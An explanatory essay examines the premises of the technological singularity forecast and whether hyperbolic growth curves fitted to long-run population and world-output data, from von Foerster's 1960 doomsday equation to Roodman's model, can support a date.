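# The Technological Singularity as a Forecast: Its Three Premises and Whether They Support a Date

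## The argument and its three premises

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which technological change transforms human society so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. The singularity forecast is the claim that accelerating technological change will bring about such a transformation, often by a stated date. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues report in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by advocates and critics, that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters expect "an event or phase" of this kind before the middle of the twenty-first century. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main cause in most versions, though robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology also appear.

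People who make the forecast argue that a technology able to transform society is now foreseeable, that technological change is speeding up, and that society has been through changes of this size before. Each of these claims may be true in some form and still leave the timing open, because whether a transformation is likely is a separate question from whether anyone can say when it will come.

### What the word has meant

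The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the term into print in 1958, in a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about technology and human life approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, made "singularity" the standard term with a paper for a NASA symposium in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the historical assumptions in AI forecasts, trace the habit of extrapolating to the historian Henry Adams, who drew up a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904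 from the doubling rate of coal extraction.

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "the singularity". In a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its bolder strong claim.

- *Accelerating change.* Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, technological change follows smooth and typically exponential curves, which allow forecasters to predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive. Kurzweil belongs here.
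- *Event horizon.* Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future after that will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong version makes that future wholly unpredictable: to know where a chess computer will move, a person has to play as well as the computer does. This was Vinge's sense.
- *Intelligence explosion.* Minds that improve minds close a feedback loop. On the strong claim each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene. Good is the source.

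Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. They claim to foresee what a superior mind will do, and they assume that progress will keep its old pace once machines take over the research. So a smooth curve might date the onset of the transformation, but nobody who accepts the event horizon or the explosion can use the same curve to date what follows.

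In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2010) counted nine meanings of the term and took the same three groups to be the main ones. Some of the others are quite different. In one, growth follows an S-shaped curve and the singularity is the midpoint, where change is fastest and begins to slow. In another, the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time, which few if any writers find plausible. Sandberg also found no agreement on whether the change would happen in one small group or across the whole economy, or on whether it would happen on the timescale of computers or of history.

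The word "singularity" is ambiguous in two further ways. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, separates a singularity of machine intelligence, which many writers treat as a danger, from one in which people merge with technology and enhance themselves, which its advocates usually describe as a triumph. The word also has a looser commercial use. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* observes that Singularity University, a training organisation, applies it to disruptions like the one digital photography brought to film. There is plenty of evidence for such disruptions, but it gives little support to the claim that society as a whole is about to change.

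### The argument in numbered form

The general form of the argument for the forecast is as follows. The wording is reconstructed from many sources and is not any one advocate's.

1. A technology now in view could change society as deeply as farming or industry did (the transformative-technology premise).
2. Technological change is getting faster and will go on doing so (the accelerating-change premise).
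3. Society has already gone through transitions of comparable size, so another is to be expected (the past-transitions premise).
4. Therefore a transformation of society on that scale is coming soon.

Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, comes closest to stating the whole argument. He calls the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century and places humanity "on the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", which he attributes to the imminent creation of greater-than-human intelligence. However, he compares the change to the appearance of human beings, while the numbered version compares it to farming and industry. The philosopher David Chalmers also has a three-premise argument, summarised in the Alignment Forum's entry on the singularity, but it covers only the intelligence explosion, moving from human-level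 AI to AI beyond the human level and then further still.

The conclusion of the numbered argument does not follow deductively from the premises, because it contains the word "soon" and none of the premises mentions a length of time. Each premise also has a weak reading that most people would accept and a strong reading that the conclusion requires, and much of the disagreement about the singularity comes from switching between the two readings.

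In its weak form, the transformative-technology premise says that AI is like electricity, a technology that spreads through the whole economy and changes most kinds of work. Few would dispute this. Fisher and Severini note that economists already treat AI as a general-purpose technology in this sense, though they mostly avoid discussing accelerating returns or intelligence explosions. The argument's conclusion requires a larger transformation, so a forecaster has to show more than that AI resembles electricity. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) draw on historical research that distinguishes levels of technological transformation. They argue that electricity and the internal combustion engine altered many parts of life, but that neither changed the nature of civilization by itself, as agriculture did, or moved measures of human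 well-being as far as the industrial revolution did.

Fisher and Severini list three questions that any position on AI's future must answer. The first is whether machines can be intelligent at all, and they cite philosophers such as John Searle, who doubt that anything non-biological could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom partly answers this doubt by suggesting that even if only biological minds can be intelligent, people might enhance those, although neurons are tens of millions of times slower than transistors. The question seems less decisive for the singularity forecast than Fisher and Severini suggest, because machines that could do research, run firms and design their successors would change society whether or not philosophers called them intelligent.

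Writers on AI often define "transformative AI" by historical comparison, as AI whose effects would match those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Anyone who uses this definition in the premise that transformative AI is in view takes the scale of the change from the past-transitions premise. The two premises are then not independent support, because a mistake about what the industrial revolution did, or how quickly it did it, would affect both. The definition also doesn't specify how fast the change must happen. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the British industrial revolution between the mid-eighteenth and the mid-nineteenth century, so a technology could match its effects and still take three or four generations to do so.

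The **accelerating-change premise** has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that some technologies improve exponentially, and computer hardware alone is enough to establish it. The strong reading is that the pace of change in society as a whole is rising and will keep rising. To argue from the weak reading to the strong one, a forecaster has to extrapolate from a few technologies to all of them, from the capability of devices to the condition of society, and from the past to the future.

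Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known attempt to argue from past technological growth to a future singularity. He concedes that any individual technology grows fast for a while and then levels off. But a new technology then takes over, and the succession of S-shaped curves, each steeper than the last, adds up to exponential growth overall. He extends the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as reasoning that this exponential trend makes the singularity inevitable, not just likely. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, reduces the argument to taking exponential growth in technology and following it to its logical conclusion.

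Kurzweil's version of the argument requires a new S-curve to begin whenever an old one levels off. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that anything under competitive pressure eventually reaches a limit, and that human progress as a whole is somewhere in the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. This concedes more than it seems to, because a forecaster needs to know how long the growth will last.

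Fisher and Severini restate the disagreement as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays roughly steady. Progress compounds into a singularity only if innovations outrun bottlenecks. The weak reading does little to settle which of these will happen, because transistors could keep improving exponentially in all three cases, provided that something else held society back in the first two.

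"Accelerating" is ambiguous. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, the number of units added per year, from relative growth, the percentage added. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 over equal periods is accelerating in absolute terms, but its relative growth is constant. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year forever also accelerates in absolute terms, so absolute acceleration alone is not enough for a singularity.

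**The past-transitions premise.** Few dispute that humanity has gone through deep transitions, most importantly farming and industrialisation. On the strong reading, these transitions also form a series, and another will follow and may already be due. Two or three cases are weak evidence for a series, and they tell us little about the time between transitions unless we have some reason to think the same process produced them all.

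*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) offers such a reason. It treats the singularity as a continuation of a rise in complexity that began with evolution. It proposes that one mechanism drives the whole rise, with living things and technologies reusing existing core processes to build capabilities at a higher level of organisation. New knowledge then improves technology, and technology helps produce more knowledge. If that is right, the past transitions share a mechanism, which strengthens the comparison. But without a measured rate, the mechanism predicts only the direction of change and can't be used to date the singularity.

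Fisher and Severini's second question is how much history a forecaster should consult. Kurzweil draws trends from billions of years of history, as do practitioners of "big history", who look for patterns across the whole age of the universe. At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to the next ten years. Fisher and Severini argue that the long view assumes the historical process stays relatively unchanged over the long term, and that people on either side tend to adopt their time frame before the argument starts. The long view needs particular justification here, because the singularity forecast is that the old process will continue and also produce something without precedent.

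### How the premises fit together

Advocates claim different degrees of certainty. Fisher and Severini call those who consider the transformation inevitable "strong transformationalists", with Vinge and Kurzweil as the main examples, and those who consider it probable "weak" ones. These labels describe a forecaster's confidence, unlike the weak and strong readings above, which concern how much a premise asserts. In 2009, Bostrom considered the transformation probable. He argued that what he called posthumanity depended on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but not guaranteed.

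Fisher and Severini list three premises that the transformationalist must defend: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology keeps progressing exponentially. Anyone who claims that the singularity is inevitable must be certain of all three. They conclude that the debate is fundamentally a philosophical one about history, which technical expertise cannot settle.

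That conclusion holds well for the strong reading of the past-transitions premise. It is less convincing for the whole argument, because a transformation does not require exponential progress. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises by the same amount every year until it overtakes human ability. Observers may experience this as sudden, since people notice differences in ability near their own level much more readily than differences far below it. So the transformative-technology premise could be enough for the conclusion without the other two, if the evidence for it were good enough. The accelerating-change premise mainly adds the claim that the transformation will happen soon.

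A singularity forecast also needs separate support for how large the break with the past would be. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge. But he denies that this would be a discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think that, on a cosmic scale, one more step in complexity would be more important than the earlier ones. He could therefore accept nearly every trend that a singularity forecaster cites and still reject the forecast.

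Belief that superhuman AI is coming could also help bring it about. Vinge's 1993 paper added competition to his earlier reasons, arguing that being first to build superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to do it. Fisher and Severini go further and suggest that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A forecast that changes people's behaviour is hard to test against history, since no prediction of farming drove earlier societies to adopt it.

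### What a date needs

Eden and colleagues gave the most useful general definition of a singularity hypothesis. Thorstad restates it as the claim that the growth of some specified quantity will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. He takes the quantity to be the intelligence of self-improving machines and argues that the claim of accelerated growth lacks support. Eden later defined the hypothesis by three components, which are acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He explains that the earlier definition took superintelligence as implied.

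The older definition is better for judging dates because it starts with a quantity. Authors have chosen very different quantities. Eden lists intelligence itself, computations per second per dollar, economic growth rates, the total output of goods and services, and the density of energy flow through a system. Acceleration in one of these is weak evidence of acceleration in the others. Computation per dollar can double every couple of years while output grows by a few percent. In his questions for a conference session on the subject, Eden (2010) asked what, "if anything", was accelerating, which metrics supported the claim, and whether any evidence could refute the hypothesis.

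To predict a date, a forecaster needs more than the definition. They also need a quantity measured over time, a functional form (the type of curve used to extend the measurements into the future), and a threshold, which is the value of the quantity at which the transformation begins. A discontinuity can't replace the threshold, because it describes what will happen but not the value at which it will happen.

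Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and explained that he based this "largely" on the steady curve of progress in computer hardware. The quantity in his forecast is hardware performance, and the form is a continuation of the existing curve. Both hardware performance and its steady growth were well documented. The threshold is less certain, because no measured amount of hardware is known to equal greater-than-human intelligence. A forecaster has to estimate that amount and then assume that the software will be ready in time.

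If hardware capacity doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much is needed shifts the forecast date by less than seven years. Tracking the wrong quantity is a far more serious error. If the obstacle to superhuman intelligence is software, data or understanding, hardware will reach the estimated threshold on schedule without producing superhuman intelligence.

Broderick (2012) quotes an older text that draws a rising curve of progress and offers four ways to extend it: flat, bending towards diminishing returns, in a straight line, or ever more steeply. The text insists on the fourth and says there is no reason "mathematical, scientific, or historical" to expect the curve to flatten. Even if this is right, "ever more steeply" covers several kinds of growth, which have very different consequences for a date.

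### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let x be the quantity, and g its present growth rate as a fraction per year. Under exponential growth the percentage rate stays constant:

dx/dt = g·x

The quantity doubles every 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), whether it is small or large. Every stretch of the curve has the same shape once the units are rescaled, so the "knee" where the curve appears to take off depends on how the axes are scaled. Exponential growth therefore does not by itself imply a date, and a forecaster has to bring in a threshold from elsewhere to get one. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

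Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with a and b above 0

The growth rate is now a·x^b, so a larger x grows faster in percentage terms as well. To find out where this leads, divide both sides by x^(1+b) and integrate from the present value x₀:

x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t

As x grows without limit, the left side shrinks to zero. The right side reaches zero at t = x₀^(−b)/(a·b). Since the present growth rate g equals a·x₀^b, that time is simply

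t = 1/(b·g)

The finite-time singularity is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. If b = 1 and the present growth rate is 6.25 percent a year, that date is 1/(1 × 0.0625) = 16 years away. The first doubling takes 8 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 16 years.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and has a ceiling K:

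dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

The percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, but very slowly at first. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is still 90 percent of r, its maximum. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling and flattens afterwards. The table compares three quantities that start at the same size and each take 8 years to double for the first time.

| Growth since the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic (b = 1) | Logistic (ceiling at 20 times the start) |
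|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| 4 times | 16 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| 8 times | 24 years | 14 years | 27 years |
| 16 times | 32 years | 15 years | 46 years |
| 1,000 times | 80 years | just under 16 years | never |

After two doublings, the exponential and logistic curves are less than a year apart, a gap that ordinary noise in the data would hide. Yet the exponential curve continues without limit, while the logistic curve has only a little over two doublings left. A forecaster who prefers the logistic curve still cannot determine its ceiling from the early data. Fisher and Severini cite Modis's 2005 fit to the spread of the internet, which put the ceiling at around 72 percent of the population. Use in the United States is now about 92 percent. Modis had presented his figure as notional, and this was an easy case because internet use cannot exceed 100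 percent of the population, whereas the history of technology has no known maximum.

The threshold hardly matters with a hyperbolic curve. In the table, the step from 16 times the starting size to 1,000 times takes less than a year. The date comes from the equation itself, which explains much of the appeal of hyperbolic fits to anyone who wants a date. But the date then depends on b. At the same present growth rate of 6.25 percent, the curve reaches infinity in 16 years if b = 1, 32 years if b = 0.5 and 160 years if b = 0.1. If b = 0, the curve is exponential and never reaches infinity, so there is no date.

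A rising percentage growth rate does not guarantee a finite-time singularity. Sandberg shows this with two nearly identical cases. If a quantity's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of its size, the quantity grows as a double exponential, which is extremely fast but finite at every date. If the rate rises with the square of the logarithm, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil leaned towards the double exponential because he found infinite information implausible. Kurzweil's curve therefore has no special date, and any year he names must come from a threshold.

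No actual quantity becomes infinite, and advocates seldom claim that one will. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* interprets the term as a critical threshold at which rapid and fundamental shifts occur, similar to a phase transition such as freezing. Sandberg notes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain mathematical singularities, which mark the limits of the theories without discrediting them elsewhere. Similarly, a growth model can describe the past well but break down near its singular date because a factor it omits has begun to matter.

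That defence answers the charge that the hyperbolic model is absurd, but it also limits what the date can mean. Growth must leave the curve before time 1/(b·g). It might shift to a new and still faster way of growing, or run into a shortage and slow down, and the equation is equally compatible with both. A finite-time singularity is therefore the latest date by which the pattern must end, and we need other evidence to tell whether a transformation of society or a levelling-off comes next.

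## Curves fitted to world population and output

Long-run figures for population and economic output are the broadest evidence for the accelerating-change premise, because a rising percentage growth rate in the world economy would mean that society as a whole was changing faster, while a trend in computer hardware covers only one technology. Over thousands of years, both population and output grew at a rising percentage rate. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to these series, and each fit gives a date at which the curve becomes infinite.

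### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, a cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with the standard models of animal populations. If births and deaths per animal stay constant, numbers grow exponentially. If crowding makes food scarce, percentage growth falls as numbers rise and the population follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies do in milk bottles. They argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger and danger, so it might grow faster in percentage terms than a smaller one.

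Any theory of hyperbolic growth has to include some effect of people on one another, an assumption that exponential growth does not require. Two villages that each grow by 2 percent a year also grow by 2 percent when counted together, even if they have no contact. The economics researcher Roodman (2020) makes this point in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

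The three authors let the growth rate rise with N, the number of people, and solved for N:

N = K / τ^k

Here τ (tau) is the number of years left before the singular date, and K and k are constants. To find the constants they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares, a method that makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

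N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

with the singular date at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years. The .87 of a year is where 13 November comes from. The root mean square error, a kind of average gap between the curve and the estimates, was about 7 percent.

In the general equation for hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), an exponent k of 0.99 corresponds to a b of about 1.01, so the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population.

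Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that, with their equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is some evidence that the pattern had held for a long time, but the errors shrink mostly because less time remained before the date. Charlemagne became emperor in 800, more than 1,200 years before the date, so an error of 300 years is about a quarter of the interval. The error is also about a quarter for Elizabeth in 1600, and about an eighth for Napoleon in 1804. All three would also have needed the equation, which von Foerster and his colleagues chose after seeing the whole series.

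Run backwards, the equation in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives a world population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is not far from other estimates. It also puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper reports this result and explains that an assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past, but it does not apply the same caution to the future.

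### Why the equation worked until 1993 and then failed

| Year | Population by the equation | Actual population | Yearly growth the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
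| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates. In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

According to SciTechDaily (2026), the equation gave better projections than most demographers did in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only from about 1993. The table suggests that the equation began to fail earlier. Population was already above the curve in 1960, and during the 1960s it grew by 2.0 percent a year when the equation required only about 1.6 percent. By 1970 it was 13 percent above the curve. Growth then slowed to 1.9 percent a year in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s while the required rate kept rising, but the earlier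 lead kept population above the curve until about 1993. The growth rate had fallen below the required rate some twenty years before that, so a forecaster who watched only the total would have noticed the failure very late.

Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Roodman cites United Nations figures in which the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. SciTechDaily credits the world with following the 1960 paper's recommendation to halve the birth rate. The rate has fallen by slightly more than half since then, but rising income is a better explanation than the paper's advice.

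World population would have stopped following the equation before 2026 even if nobody had wanted fewer children. By 2020 it would have had to grow by 14 percent a year, which requires at least 14 births a year for every hundred people. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so each would have needed to give birth roughly every 21 months.

The margin of 5.5 years measures how far the singular date could move if population follows the equation and the gaps between curve and data are random. It leaves out the chance that population follows some other equation. The 24 estimates stop in the 1950s, so they cannot distinguish the hyperbola from a curve that tracks it until 1960, then bends towards a ceiling and has no singular date.

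The formula 1/(b·g) gives the number of years until the singularity, where g is the annual rate of population growth. With b at about 1, the result was some 50 years at the 2 percent growth of the 1960s. At the 1 percent growth of 2020, it is about 100 years, so the predicted date is further away than it was sixty years earlier.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues had only a general idea of how communication might speed up growth, but Kremer supplied an economic mechanism. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

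Kremer combined this with the assumption of Thomas Malthus that technology limits population. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where α is between 0 and 1 because each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A/p^(1−α). Population grows whenever this income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below, so in the long run population settles at the size the technology can feed:

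p = (A / subsistence income)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Technology itself grows in proportion to the number of potential inventors, at a rate of c·p. Putting the two together gives

percentage growth of population = c·p / (1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, the same pattern that von Foerster's group had found in the data.

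Kremer tested whether population growth rises with population size, using estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and growth was near zero when the population was near zero. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, population growth would have been no faster with billions of people than with millions. Population size alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When he gave longer periods more weight, this fell to 62 percent, but the relationship stayed about as steep. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results.

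A correlation between two things that both rise over time is weak evidence that one causes the other. Kremer's more interesting test compares regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when the ice age ended and rising seas covered the land bridges between them. If his theory is right, larger regions, which started with more people, should have invented more, and their population density should have grown faster.

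| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

The ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the means of making fire. The last people on Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the two rankings would match by chance once in 120 times.

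That is decent evidence that population matters, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. When set to reproduce the Old World's population density, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the real figure. A larger landmass also has more species to farm, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

Kremer's theory also explains why the hyperbola had to end. As technology improves faster, population can't grow quickly enough to absorb the gains, so income per person begins to rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth peaks and then declines, as it did from the 1960s, without famine or collapse. Kremer started from almost the same curve as von Foerster but reached the opposite conclusion, because he asked what produced the curve and whether that cause would last.

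More people may still produce more ideas, but more output no longer leads to more people. A forecaster who expects the old acceleration to resume needs another way for more output to produce more ideas, and the usual candidate is AI that does research in place of a growing population.

### Fits to economic output

Output might keep accelerating when population does not, since better machines and methods also raise production. Researchers therefore fitted the same kind of curve to gross world product (the total output of the world economy) and to output per person.

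In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted several related curves to two thousand years of population and output data and more than a century of financial data. The simplest curve was a power law that reaches infinity at a critical date, as in the 1960 paper. For output they relied on the economist DeLong (1998), who had extended estimates of world output back to one million BC. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime"; they did not expect anything to become infinite.

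In *Human wealth evolution*, Sibani and Rasmussen (2020) fitted a similar equation to eight centuries of output per person in three countries. They proposed that wealth pays for better communication, from printing presses to the internet, which in turn produces more wealth. The fits gave singular dates of 2023 for Sweden, 2026 for the United Kingdom and 2045 for France.

Sibani and Rasmussen claim in their summary that data ending around 1900 give similar dates, so the singularity was predictable more than a century ago. Their detailed results support this for Britain, where the data available in 1750 are enough. For France and Sweden, the date settles only once the data run to 1950 or later. Growth rates also let us check the dates before they arrive. When b is 1, a curve ten years from its singularity is growing by 10 percent a year. British output per person should therefore have grown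 by about 10 percent in 2016, but actual growth was far lower. They acknowledge that their trend overshoots the data near the present.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman built the most careful model of this kind, in work for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Where y is gross world product, his equation has the form

yearly change in y = s·y^(1+b) + δ·y + random shocks

The first term represents hyperbolic growth, in which society reinvests part of its output in whatever makes it productive. The second term, with δ below zero, represents depreciation, such as tools wearing out and people forgetting skills. The shocks arrive continuously, and their effects carry forward. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, the economy stays smaller for that time and so grows more slowly afterwards.

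Roodman's main advance on earlier work is his treatment of chance. Kremer added a separate random error to each period but did not model how a shock in one decade alters growth in the next. Roodman treats recorded history as one of many paths that the same equation could have produced. For each date, he calculates the range of likely outputs given the output at the previous date, and he chooses the constants that make the actual record most probable. In simulated data with a known b, his estimates of b had less than half the spread of those from the older method.

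His preferred data begin in 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at 1.6 billion dollars, and end in 2019 at 73.6 trillion. He estimates b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Under the equation, half of the possible paths from the 2019 level reach infinity by 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

Like von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years, that last probability holds only if the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong must be vastly larger than 1 in 10^69.

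The median date changes little when the ancient figures are adjusted for possible error. It moves to 2050 when Roodman divides the oldest figures by about 2.7 and later ones by less, and to 2043 when he multiplies them instead. With data reaching back a million years, the median is 2041 if he uses ten-yearly figures after 1950 and 2060 if he uses yearly ones.

The date is much more sensitive to recent figures. To compare his series with DeLong's, Roodman cut it off at 2000, which gave a median date of 2031. DeLong's series gave 2022. Including the years to 2019 moves Roodman's median from 2031 to 2047.

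The formula 1/(b·g) helps to explain what is going on. At world growth of 3 percent a year, the time left is:

- 33 years if b = 1
- about 61 years if b = 0.55
- about 333 years if b = 0.1

Roodman's own b therefore gives about 61 years to infinity, but his median date, 2047, is only 28 years after 2019. His date is earlier because he starts from the size of the economy, and his fitted curve predicts faster growth for an economy of that size than the world actually has. A smooth curve with b = 0.55 that is 28 years from infinity must already be growing by about 6.5 percent a year. Anyone who quotes 2047 is assuming that growth will first jump to roughly twice its present rate.

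Roodman tested his model for failures of this sort and reported them. If the model is right, the actual figures should fall at random within the ranges it predicts. Instead, they come out higher and higher relative to those ranges through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and then lower and lower from 1960. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier pattern allowed for, and growth since 1960 has not sped up as the model requires. Both departures become larger when he fits the model only to data from before each date.

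The same equation does badly with other series. It gives a median date of 2175 when fitted to population alone. When it is fitted to world output per person, b is 1.7 and the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. Output per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, and no single value of b can reproduce both.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He names several things the model omits, including the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output began to explode as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to nearly zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. This claim is weaker than a forecast of a specific date, and easier to defend.

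### How good the data are

All of these fits depend on guesses about the distant past. In one widely used set of historical estimates, the uncertainty in world population is 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 5 percent for 1900. Roodman adopted these margins and gave the oldest figures about a third the weight of modern ones.

The datasets also share sources. Kremer took his population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied on the same atlas for his population figures before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for What We Owe the Future, a book about the long-term future. DeLong used Kremer's population series, and Roodman used McEvedy and Jones for population and Maddison for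 income. Much of the agreement among their curves therefore comes from the atlas.

The early evidence for output is even thinner. Roodman assumes that everyone's income was 400 dollars a year up to 10,000 BCE. He has no measurements of income between then and the year 1, so he assumes that it rose in step with population. His output series for that period is therefore calculated from the population series. The same assumption makes average income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death.

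### Smooth acceleration or a few steps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, argued that such data cannot support a smooth hyperbola. He pointed out that most population figures before the twentieth century are rough guesses, and that as late as the 1970s experts' estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. When he fitted a growth equation to the population data up to 1700, the plausible values of b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, the value at which growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

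Garfinkel also offered a different account of the record, in which foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in different ways and for different reasons. Farmers could accumulate land, animals and better crops, which nomadic foragers could not, and industrial societies added fossil fuels and organised research. If the data were poor enough, a few jumps in the growth rate would look much like continuous acceleration. The best-known model of this type is the economist Robin Hanson's sequence of growth modes. Garfinkel supported this account with archaeological evidence from radiocarbon dating, which suggests that population growth jumped in different regions at different times as intensive farming took hold.

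The growth that led up to the industrial revolution is also hard to interpret. World population rose strongly between 1500 and 1800, but potatoes and maize from the Americas probably account for a good part of the rise. An exchange of crops between continents can happen only once, so it is weak evidence of a general tendency for growth to speed up.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended the long-run acceleration with a calculation that can be illustrated using Kremer's figures. Population grew 3.6-fold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied about 1,800 times over the previous ten thousand years, but the estimates show a 42-fold increase. For there to have been no acceleration, the population in 10,000 BC would have to have been about 90,000 instead of 4 million, a larger error than even these data are likely to contain.

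Christiano's test shows that growth sped up well before industrialization, but not that it sped up smoothly. The data would also pass the test if growth had jumped once when farming spread and then been uneven for several thousand years.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated on the wrong value of b. Much of Garfinkel's criticism was aimed at the value close to 1 that Kremer and von Foerster had found, but any b above 0 gives a finite-time singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. Roodman also objected that critics who propose steps seldom say how large the random errors around the steps may be. Unless they do, any shape fits the data, because any mismatch can be attributed to random error.

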